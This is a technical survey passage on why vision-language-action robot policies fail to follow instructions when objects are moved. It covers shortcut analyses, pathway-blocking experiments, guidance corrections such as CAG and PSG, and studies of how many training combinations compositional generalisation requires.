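This result has two possible explanations, because the old place is both where the object used to be and where the arm always went in that scene. To distinguish them, the researchers left the scene unchanged and requested a different object, using an instruction from that object's own training task. They chose scenes where the requested object was no longer in its training place and the scene's usual target stood somewhere other than that place. A policy guided by the scene should go to the usual target, one that associates the instruction with a fixed location should go to the requested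 object's training place, and one that finds the object in the image should go to the object.

| Policy | Episodes | Scene's usual place | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
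| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues call the first pattern a scene shortcut and the second an instruction shortcut. Both are substitutions, but the instruction shortcut would be easy to mistake for following the instruction, because the arm changes direction when the request changes. The policy treats the name of an object as the name of a place, like the agent that learned "butter" as a word for "left". There was almost no blending, since the gripper rarely closed anywhere except at a familiar place.

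The distinction also affects how to read the LIBERO-CF results, in which π0.5 seemed to follow the scene. The Object suite has only two training places, so a newly requested item's training place is often where the scene's usual target stands. In those cases, a policy that goes to the item's training place touches the same object as one that follows the scene, and the contact rate does not distinguish between them. The explanation may be simpler for background objects, since the policy never had to pick them up in training and so never learned a place for them.

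Success also depended on how far the item had moved. On a grid of new positions for ten grocery items, π0.5 closed on the item in 179 of 200 episodes when it had moved less than 20 cm, in 16 of 143 at 20 to 30 cm, and in none of 246 beyond that. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy heads for a memorized place and uses its cameras for local corrections, which would let it handle small moves without locating the object by name.

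These results come from policies fine-tuned on very narrow data, in which each item's name was always paired with the same place. A policy trained with the milk in many places might do much better.

### Attention on the object, the arm at its old place

The arm may return to the old place whether or not the policy has found the object, so Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the tokens for the object's name attended to the image patches that showed it.

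In π0.5, attention from the object's name followed the object when it was moved. When a wine bottle was moved, the share of this attention on its new position rose from 0 to 30 per cent. Averaged over nine objects, the image patches showing the moved object received 6.4 times as much attention as the average patch. In the four other policies measured this way, the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.5.

This difference probably arose before fine-tuning. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 are all built on the vision-language model PaliGemma, in which the name's attention also follows the object, and were fine-tuned on the same LIBERO demonstrations. But after general robot training and before LIBERO fine-tuning, only π0.5 still had this pattern.

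Attention alone is weak evidence about behaviour, because a network can attend to a patch without using the information in it. π0.5 usually sent the arm to the old place anyway. The researchers had to change the flow of information in the network to find out whether the object's location had any effect.

### Blocking each route from instruction to action

In π0.5, the instruction can influence movement by two routes. Information can pass from the instruction to the image tokens, and from there to the action tokens, which represent the next movements. Zhang and colleagues call this the grounding pathway because it can link a name to something visible. On the direct pathway, information passes straight from the instruction to the action tokens.

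The researchers blocked one route at a time by setting the relevant attention weights to zero throughout the network. Each condition had 200 position-test episodes: five tasks, each run from 20 starting states with two random seeds. In two of the tasks, the requested item had moved to the other training place, where the arm might go just because it was trained to. The researchers did not count reaches in those two tasks but kept the episodes in the total, so the highest possible count was 120. The table shows where the gripper first closed.

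| π0.5 | Counted reaches to the moved item | Closed at the item's old place | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway blocked | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct pathway blocked | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both blocked | 4 | 86 | 8 |

(The last column includes the two tasks left out of the first, which is why it can be higher.)

Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated the reaches, so the policy had been using the object's visible location in those 29 episodes. Blocking the direct pathway raised reaches from 24 to 53 per cent of the 120 episodes that could count, so the same instruction had also been pulling the arm towards the old place. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave 35 reaches with neither pathway blocked, 0 with the grounding pathway blocked and 71 with the direct pathway blocked.

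In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked and in 213 of 250 with the grounding pathway blocked. Either pathway alone is usually enough when the object is in its original place, so ordinary benchmark scores would not show which one a policy depends on.

Another experiment tested what the direct pathway carries. The image tokens read the correct instruction, for orange juice, but the action tokens read an instruction for a different item. The arm went to that other item's training place in 16 of 50 episodes, which it never did when the action tokens read the correct instruction or none. When the image tokens read no instruction and the action tokens still read the one for the other item, the arm went there in all 50 episodes, compared with 30 when neither read an instruction. An instruction can therefore send the arm to a location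 through the direct pathway even when the named object isn't there.

None of this carried over to π0. With its direct pathway blocked, 198 of 200 first gripper closes were still at the old place, and the policy never reached for the moved object. That fits its attention pattern, since blocking a shortcut can't help much if the network has no usable information about where the object went.

### Decoding and patching target information

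In related experiments cited by Zhang and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues found that a classifier could identify the requested object from a fine-tuned VLA policy's internal representations while the arm was reaching for something else. The goal encoder may therefore have encoded the right goal even when the policy pursued another one, although a classifier can pick up information that the policy never uses.

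Patching gives stronger evidence because researchers change the code and observe the result. Swann and colleagues copied image tokens into π0.5 from a run with a different instruction, which could redirect the arm to that run's target. They found information about the target's location in later text tokens as well as in the image tokens. Chen and colleagues replaced everything that π0.5's action tokens read with the corresponding tokens from another task, and the arm went to that task's object.

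These interventions show that the tokens can control where the arm goes, but not whether the arm follows habit or the object's name when the two indicate different places. The blocking experiments provide that evidence.

### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

If the instruction has too little influence, one remedy is to increase it while the robot is running. Fang and colleagues do this with counterfactual action guidance (CAG). The robot computes its next movements twice, with the instruction and without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

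a_CAG = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without).

Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy. Suppose the requested object is on the right, but the arm would move 4 cm left without an instruction and 2 cm left with one. With ω = 1.5, the setting for π0 and π0.5, the arm moves 1 cm left. With ω = 3, the setting for OpenVLA-OFT, it moves 2 cm right. Larger values weaken the scene's influence further but make the movements less accurate.

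The simplest version gets a_without by leaving out the instruction. Another version requires more training because it uses a second policy that never receives instructions. On LIBERO-CF, the simple version raised π0.5's contact with the requested object from 30.8 to 40.5 per cent and its success from 13.2 to 16.8 per cent. The trained version raised contact to 46.3 per cent and success to 21.7 per cent, but the arm still touched the scene's training object in 52.2 per cent of trials. For OpenVLA-OFT, the trained version raised contact with the requested object only from 4.7 to 11.3 per cent.

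On the real arm, the trained version raised contact by 9.4 points and success by 17.2 points on average. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance cannot supply a skill the policy lacks. When they gave π0.5 no demonstrations of four alternative tasks, guidance improved putting a cup on a plate from 3 to 8 successes in 10, but the other three tasks stayed at 0. With one demonstration of each, total successes on the four tasks rose from 8 to 20 out of 40.

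*Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) points out that this kind of correction is always on and uses a strength set by hand. This can hurt performance when the policy was already right. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the simple version lowered π0.5's success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7 to 87.7 per cent, and on the Long suite from 92.4 to 73.0 per cent. Fang and colleagues report that their real robot maintained its performance on familiar tasks, but they used the trained version in that test.

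A more basic problem is that CAG amplifies every effect of the instruction, including the shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues moved the alphabet soup, CAG reduced π0.5's reaches for it from 21 to 5 out of 50. The arm usually closed on the butter, which now stood where the soup had been.

### Amplifying one route and suppressing the other

Pathway-separated guidance (PSG), Zhang and colleagues' own correction, treats the two routes separately. π0.5 generates movements by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in ten small steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity v, the direction and size of the next adjustment. PSG computes two further velocities, v_names-hidden, in which the main camera's image tokens cannot read the object names, and v_direct-blocked, in which the action tokens cannot read the instruction. The differences measure what each route contributes:

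v_g = v − v_names-hidden

v_d = v − v_direct-blocked

The corrected velocity is

v_PSG = v + 5v_g − v_d.

Suppose the grounding pathway contributes +1, towards the object's new position, and the direct pathway contributes −2, towards the old one. If nothing else moves the arm and the effects add, v is −1. CAG with ω = 1.5 amplifies the whole instruction by half, which gives −1.5 and moves the arm to the old position faster. PSG gives −1 + 5 + 2 = 6, which moves the arm towards the object.

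PSG needs no training and no outside information about where the object is. The table gives percentages for π0.5 with and without the two corrections. A trial counts as a reach if the first object the gripper closes on is the requested one or, in tasks without grasping, if the first object it touches is the requested one.

| Test | π0.5 | With CAG | With PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks, success | 96.7 | 87.7 | 95.2 |
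| LIBERO-PRO, objects moved, reach | 62.6 | 61.1 | 76.5 |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects moved, success | 31.7 | 29.6 | 44.7 |
| LIBERO-PRO, new request, reach | 44.6 | 47.7 | 50.4 |
| LIBERO-PRO, new request, success | 29.6 | 32.1 | 34.3 |
| LIBERO-CF (three suites), reach | 17.7 | 24.7 | 30.9 |
| LIBERO-CF (three suites), success | 12.3 | 17.9 | 18.2 |

The averages for moved objects include the Spatial suite, where π0.5 already reached the target 90 per cent of the time. On the Object suite, PSG raised the rate of reaching the target from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent and the success rate from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. Some of these episodes shared tasks or starting states with the ones used to choose the weights 5 and 1. In episodes that shared neither, the rate of reaching the target still rose from 18.2 to 42.5 per cent.

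PSG doesn't change the network's weights, so these gains mean that π0.5 could already fetch many of the objects it ignored. This fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization.

Almost all of the gains, though, came from five of the ten Object tasks. The robot reached the milk in 46 of 50 episodes, up from 0, but still never reached the BBQ sauce, salad dressing or ketchup. The name "BBQ sauce" did not direct the model's attention specifically to the sauce, so PSG had no useful signal to amplify. On π0, where attention from an object's name does not follow the object when it is moved, PSG produced only 6 reaches in 500 episodes.

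PSG reached only 50 per cent of objects in the Goal suite that were moved more than 30 cm from their training positions, up from 24 per cent. When the researchers replaced its grounding signal with a push towards the object's true position, it reached 81 per cent, so the network's signal was often too weak or inaccurate to redirect the arm. Even then, the task succeeded in only 18 per cent of episodes, which suggests that grasping and placing the displaced objects was a separate difficulty.

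Retraining can work as well as PSG or better. RSS, a fine-tuned version of π0.5 with its own form of guidance, reached moved objects 78.7 per cent of the time on average, slightly more often than PSG. It did much better than PSG on the Object suite, at 78.8 per cent, and worse on the Goal suite.

### Robots reported to follow recombined instructions

*π0.7* (2026) is more optimistic. It presents a general-purpose robot model from the same series as π0.5 and reports that the model recombines skills to solve new tasks. The paper concedes that it is becoming hard to tell what is truly novel, and that the model may be "remixing" behaviour from other situations. It argues that remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation, and that the practical result is the same because a user can simply ask for the task.

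That is a fair answer for someone who wants a task done. It doesn't show whether the model can pursue a combination missing from its training, because the model could succeed from memory if the data already paired the same kinds of object and place.

Current datasets are so large that it is hard to check whether a pairing is new to the model. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Riemann-1.0*, trained a robot model on more than 200,000 hours of first-person video of people, over 12,000 hours of demonstrations with handheld or wearable devices, and over 20,000 hours of robot recordings. A pairing that no robot demonstrated may still appear in the human videos. The team's software labelled those videos by task, scene and object, so it should be possible in principle to search them for the pairings used in a test.

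The model scored 99.0 per cent on the standard LIBERO tasks. Policies given no instructions can also do well on three of the four suites, so this is little evidence of instruction following, let alone recombination. Its 62.6 per cent on RoboCasa-365, a benchmark of longer, multi-step tasks, is more relevant, but a high score there still depends on which compositions were in the training data.

Two smaller studies specify what they excluded from training. Both concern new sequences of skills, which *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* distinguishes from new pairings of object and place. *RoboCoach* (2026) trained expert policies for separate skills and tested them on four sequences excluded from training, with 20 trials of each on real robots. The experts completed 65 per cent of the trials when table setting led into tea making, 35 per cent when pressing two buttons in reverse order, 25 per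 cent when placing shoes in a box in reverse order, and 15 per cent when pressing a button and pulling a lamp cord. A single VLA never succeeded. Dividing the work among experts therefore helped, but most trials still failed.

*Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) instead proposes a way to improve a single VLA. Existing demonstrations contain the separate skills that a new combination needs, and the method uses them as extra supervision during fine-tuning, without generating demonstrations of the combination.

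*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) describes a test that combines a new sequence with a new pairing. The instruction was to place a bookmark and then a pen on an open book. The robot training data included placing a bookmark on a book and placing a pen in a holder or on a ruler, but not placing a pen on a book.

π0.5 and another robot policy, OpenWAM-α, each failed in all ten attempts. They either placed the bookmark and stopped or moved the pen out of order. Stopping after the bookmark looks like the completion of a familiar task in place of the requested one, although a policy that did not know how to continue would behave the same way. A frontier AI agent that controlled the robot directly succeeded in all ten attempts without a demonstration.

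The difference is striking, but it comes from one instruction and ten attempts per system. The agent's training data are also separate from the robot data. If the agent was built on a general-purpose model, it had probably encountered pens on books many times in text and images, so the combination may not have been new to it, though it was new to the two robot policies.

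## How much of the combination space training must cover

The robot policies that returned to the milk's old place had been trained only to pick it up there. More varied demonstrations are the obvious remedy, but nobody can demonstrate every object in every place on every table. Several groups have therefore kept the model fixed and varied the training combinations to find out how many it needs and which ones.

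### Patterns on a four-by-four grid

Four colours and four shapes make 16 combinations. Four of these are enough to show every colour and shape: a red cube, a blue ball, a green cone and a yellow cylinder. But each colour then appears with only one shape, so a learner cannot separate the effect of colour from the effect of shape.

In a table of four colours and four shapes, one full row and one full column contain seven cells. An agent trained on them sees red in every shape and cubes in every colour, so each attribute changes while the other stays fixed. If the readout is additive, these seven cells determine the other nine. So do the seven cells of a staircase through the table: red cube, blue cube, blue ball, green ball, green cone, yellow cone, yellow cylinder.

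Seven cells are the minimum, because an additive four-by-four table has seven unknowns. An additive formula can fit any seven numbers in either of these two patterns, so it would take an eighth cell to detect an interaction between colour and shape.

Which combinations training includes matters too. Suppose training includes red and blue cubes and balls, plus green and yellow cones and cylinders. That makes eight combinations, and every color and shape appears in two of them. But the two groups share no color or shape, so even an additive learner cannot infer the red cone.

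The number of training goals that require both words of the instruction also matters for an agent that chooses between objects. The table is for the case where the distractors come from the same training combinations.

| Training pattern | Cells | Completes an additive table? | Goals that require both words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 4 | No | 0 |
| Row and column | 7 | Yes | 1 |
| Staircase | 7 | Yes | 5 |
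| Two separate blocks | 8 | No | 8 |

With the row and column, an agent asked for a green cube can look for anything green. Only the red cube requires both words. The agent could learn to follow whichever word is unusual. Asked for a "green ball", where both words are unusual, it might go to a green cube or a red ball. On the staircase, that shortcut fails for most of the training goals.

### Collecting robot demonstrations

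*Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared these patterns for robots that learn by imitation. If a scene has N factors with k values each, covering every combination takes kᴺ scene settings, while showing every value at least once takes a number of changes proportional to kN.

Their simulated arm moved an object or opened a door while five factors varied, each with ten values: the object's position and texture, the table's texture, the camera position and the distractors. When only two factors varied, the diagonal, the row and column (their "L") and the staircase generally did better than random sampling on the pick-and-place task. With 20 changes to the scene, these three strategies came close to a policy trained on all 100 combinations. Every policy had the same number of demonstrations, 100.

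The diagonal's success is consistent with the grid example because most of these factors did not affect what the robot had to do. A policy that should ignore both table texture and camera position doesn't need to separate their effects. The experiment tests whether the robot can perform a skill in new conditions, which is easier than choosing between a green ball and a green cube.

When all five factors varied, there were 100,000 combinations and 1,000 demonstrations, and only the staircase pattern did substantially better than random sampling. It was also the only pattern that benefited significantly from doubling the demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 without adding more changes to the scene.

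Gao and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to put a fork in a container. The type and position of the fork, the type of container, and the height and texture of the table each had four values, giving 1,024 combinations. The row-and-column pattern covered 16 of them, with ten demonstrations each. They then tested the arm on 90 combinations in which two factors had familiar values that had never occurred together in training.

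The policy succeeded on 59 of the 90 when its training also included BridgeData V2, a large set of earlier robot recordings, and on 28 without those recordings. A policy trained with the recordings, but with all 160 new demonstrations from a single combination, succeeded on 22. Neither the recordings nor the variation in the new demonstrations was enough alone. BridgeData V2 may also contain some of the tested pairings in another form, so the policy may have seen more than the 16 combinations in the new demonstrations.

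Some factors recombined much better than others. New fork types worked in eight of nine cases with each of the other factors, while new fork positions combined with new table heights worked in only two of nine. Fork position and table height both change the grasp, so the robot needed a movement it had never seen. Similarly, the image models needed pixels that depend on shape and position together.

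Pretrained vision networks did not replace robot data. On 27 of the test combinations, the policy with the frozen R3M network succeeded twice and the one with frozen VC-1 never did, while the policy trained with the robot dataset BridgeData V2 succeeded 15 times.

In two new kitchens, the staircase policy succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, the row-and-column policy in 24, and the policy trained without variation in one. When trained without BridgeData V2, the staircase policy succeeded in none and the row-and-column policy in 11, so the staircase's advantage depended on that data. The kitchens also had unfamiliar countertops and lighting, so these trials involved some extrapolation.

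### More images or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers to name two attributes of each picture. Each attribute had n values, and each value appeared in training with k values of the other attribute.

When each attribute had three values and each value appeared with two partners in training, the classifiers were nearly perfect on familiar combinations and much worse on unseen ones. For coloured digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78 per cent, to below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. This would be expected if the network had learned that a certain digit is never red. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one attribute fell much less, by 3 to 17 per cent.

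The researchers then quadrupled the number of training images without adding combinations, and accuracy on new combinations still dropped by 60 to 80 per cent. However, each value had only one partner in this experiment (a diagonal layout), so no number of images could have separated the attributes. The result is weaker evidence about better layouts, and Gao's staircase did benefit from more demonstrations.

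Adding combinations helped a great deal. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases:

- Below about 10 per cent of the combinations, the networks did no better than chance on new ones.
- Between 25 and 75 per cent, accuracy on new combinations reached 60 to 80 per cent. A simple classifier trained on every combination could read both attributes from the network's features.
- Above 75 per cent, accuracy exceeded 90 per cent on most datasets. The features were now close to a sum of one vector for each attribute, such as "red" plus "square".

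These scores are biased upward because the researchers used the test combinations to choose the best version of each network. They also found that having more values per attribute helped, but coverage rose at the same time. With n values per attribute, each value had n − 1 partners, so going from three values to ten raised the share of combinations covered from 67 to 90 per cent.

They prove that if features are exactly additive and the vectors are independent enough, a classifier needs to train on only two combinations per value to handle all the others. On the four-by-four grid, that is eight cells, which must link all the values, unlike the cells in the two separate blocks. But their networks developed nearly additive features only after training on most of the grid.

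Pretraining provides part of this structure. When classifiers were trained on two combinations per attribute value, the best pretrained network exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on at least one attribute in every dataset, but no network was reliable on all attributes. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape. All the pretrained networks improved when their classifiers were trained on more combinations.

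### Plain networks and many tasks

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, but in its experiments, scaling the data means adding distinct tasks, not more examples of the same ones.

Each task combines up to K modules from a set of M. In the main experiments, each module is a weight matrix, and a small network built from a weighted sum of the chosen matrices defines the correct outputs. A plain fully connected network receives an input and a task code and must produce the correct output. With 16 modules, there are 560 ways to choose three.

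Given enough training tasks, the plain network handled the held-out ones, and larger networks did better. The number of training tasks required grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, which is the best evidence that training doesn't always have to cover a fixed share of the space. The findings also held in a grid world where tasks combined several reward functions and the network had to learn the best policy for each combination.

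With good coverage, a disentangled goal input had no clear advantage over other formats. Networks scored perfectly on held-out tasks (R² = 1.00) whether the task code listed the modules or scrambled them so that every number mixed several modules. They scored 0.97 when the task was described through examples. The nonlinear codes sometimes required larger networks.

A linear decoder could recover the modules from the hidden layers of the successful networks. In networks that failed, this information faded in the deeper layers, even when the input had listed the modules explicitly. Coverage seems to have led the successful networks to form a structured code, so these results do not show that structure is unnecessary.

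Redhardt and colleagues also find that a training layout prevents success if it omits a module or if some group of modules appears only with its own members, as in the two separate blocks. They prove that such a gap leaves several task families consistent with the same data. Rarely seen modules also lowered performance, but a few especially common ones did no harm.

A further theorem shows that a network can approximate the whole task family with a number of neurons that grows linearly with the number of modules, while memorising every task would take exponentially more. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the compact solution. The experiments also used synthetic tasks that the code specified completely, which is an easier problem than an agent faces with an ambiguous instruction and a cluttered camera image.

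### Robot tasks with four components

*CompoSuite* (Mendez, Hussing and colleagues, 2022) is a test closer to robotics. Each of its 256 simulated tasks combines a robot arm, an object, an obstacle and an objective, with four options for each. The agent receives a list of the task's components along with exact positions, and learns from reward.

The experiment compared an ordinary network with a modular one of the same size, which had a separate module for each arm, object, obstacle and objective. The table gives success rates on held-out tasks.

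| Training tasks | Ordinary network | Modular network |
|---|---|---|
| 56 of all 256 | 18% | 8% |
| 224 of all 256 | 41% | 88% |
| 32 of the 64 tasks for one arm | 49% | 12% |
| 56, only one of them pick-and-place | 9% | 1% |

The modular network needed much more coverage before its structure helped. Each module trains only on the tasks that use it, which average 14 when there are 56 training tasks and 56 when there are 224. The ordinary network shares all its weights across tasks and did better when examples were scarce.

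Even at 88 per cent coverage, the ordinary network did not catch up. But recombination may not have been its main difficulty, because the network did not do much better on familiar tasks. Mendez and colleagues suggest that it used separate parts of its capacity for separate tasks and gradually ran out of capacity.

Another check tested whether the agents were solving new tasks by reusing the policy for a similar familiar one. For each new task with some success, the check used the best policy from the training tasks that differed in one component. That policy's success rate poorly predicted the agent's own (R² = 0.19 for the ordinary network and 0.03 for the modular one). This counts against reuse as an explanation of the successes, but it doesn't rule out substitution in the failures, which the check excluded.

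When training included a single pick-and-place task, the ordinary network succeeded on 30 per cent of new pick-and-place tasks with the same arm and 3 per cent with other arms. It had apparently learned the objective as specific to that arm.

*Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues, 2022) found that existing methods for learning from recorded data also failed to generalise to unseen combinations, although they partly learned the training tasks. Low coverage has been a problem for larger robot policies too. In *RoboHiMan* (2025), training for π0 and π0.5 included 4 of 12 multi-step tasks. Both policies did moderately well on those four and failed almost completely on the other eight.

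Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, got much further on CompoSuite by generating the missing data. Their model learns to produce recordings of robot behaviour, using a separate encoder for each component and attention to connect them. The researchers use it to generate data for an unseen combination, train a policy on that data, and test the policy in the simulator. If the policy succeeds often enough, they add the data to the training set for the next round. Policies trained this way eventually solved nearly all the held-out tasks.

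This method combines structure with coverage, and versions with a single shared encoder did worse. The later rounds also depend on trying the held-out tasks in the simulator, so those tasks are no longer completely unseen. On a real robot, each of those trials would take time and could damage something.

### How rare the informative cases can be

An attribute pairing may appear in training but too rarely to change what the agent learns. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using agents that receive no goal input. In one of their mazes, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".

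Let α be the share of training mazes in which the two goals call for different behaviour. If the best possible score is 1, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average, so with α = 0.001 it scores within a thousandth of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when α is no larger than the training method's margin of error, maximising average reward can produce an agent that pursues the proxy.

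In their experiments, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until α reached about 10 per cent in two environments and 1 per cent in a third. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2 per cent was enough in CoinRun, so the threshold evidently depends on the task.

Training needs a smaller share of informative levels if it stores and replays the levels on which the agent has high regret. Regret is the best achievable score minus the agent's own. An agent that heads for the corner has no regret in ordinary mazes and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so replay makes the informative mazes a larger part of training. In the cheese maze, all of the replay methods produced the intended behaviour at α = 1 per cent. The most advanced one, which also edited stored levels and used the exact best score to calculate regret, did so at every positive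 α tested in all three environments, down to 0.001 per cent.

When the best possible score is unknown, the level-editing method has to estimate it from the highest score achieved so far. In a game with keys and chests, agents rarely earned high scores on the informative levels by chance, so the estimates were too low and the method did worse than random sampling.

A held-out combination corresponds to α = 0, where replay cannot help because there are no levels with that combination to replay. The level-editing method still worked at α = 0 when its edits could create informative levels. For a robot, this means a few scenes with the milk in an unusual place could be given more weight in training, but someone has to be able to create such scenes and reward the right behaviour in them.

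### Coverage in place of built-in structure

In some controlled settings, plain networks can learn to recombine attributes from training coverage, without structured representations. Redhardt's plain networks needed no special design, Qiu and colleagues' transformer learned to combine colour and shape, and Hill and colleagues' agent got better at handling "not" when trained on more words. In Kapl and colleagues' tests, dense features caught up with slots.

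These successes required more data, larger models or more computation, and the researchers could list every attribute and generate any combination. Robot operators usually cannot do this, and each scene in their demonstrations tends to appear with only one task.

The size of the space then becomes the main constraint. Five attributes with ten values each make 100,000 combinations. A row-and-column pattern extended to five attributes needs only 46 of them, but it never shows two unusual values together. Showing every pair of values takes at least 100 combinations, since each combination contains ten of the 1,000 pairs. Showing every triple takes at least 1,000. If training had to cover three quarters of the whole space, as it did for the image classifiers with just two attributes, it would need 75,000.

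The amount of training data needed depends on how many attributes interact at once. Gao and colleagues suggest covering the physical factors, which recombined poorly in their tests, more exhaustively. Crossing every fork position with every table height takes 16 combinations. Crossing all five of their factors would take 1,024 combinations, or 10,240 demonstrations at ten per combination.
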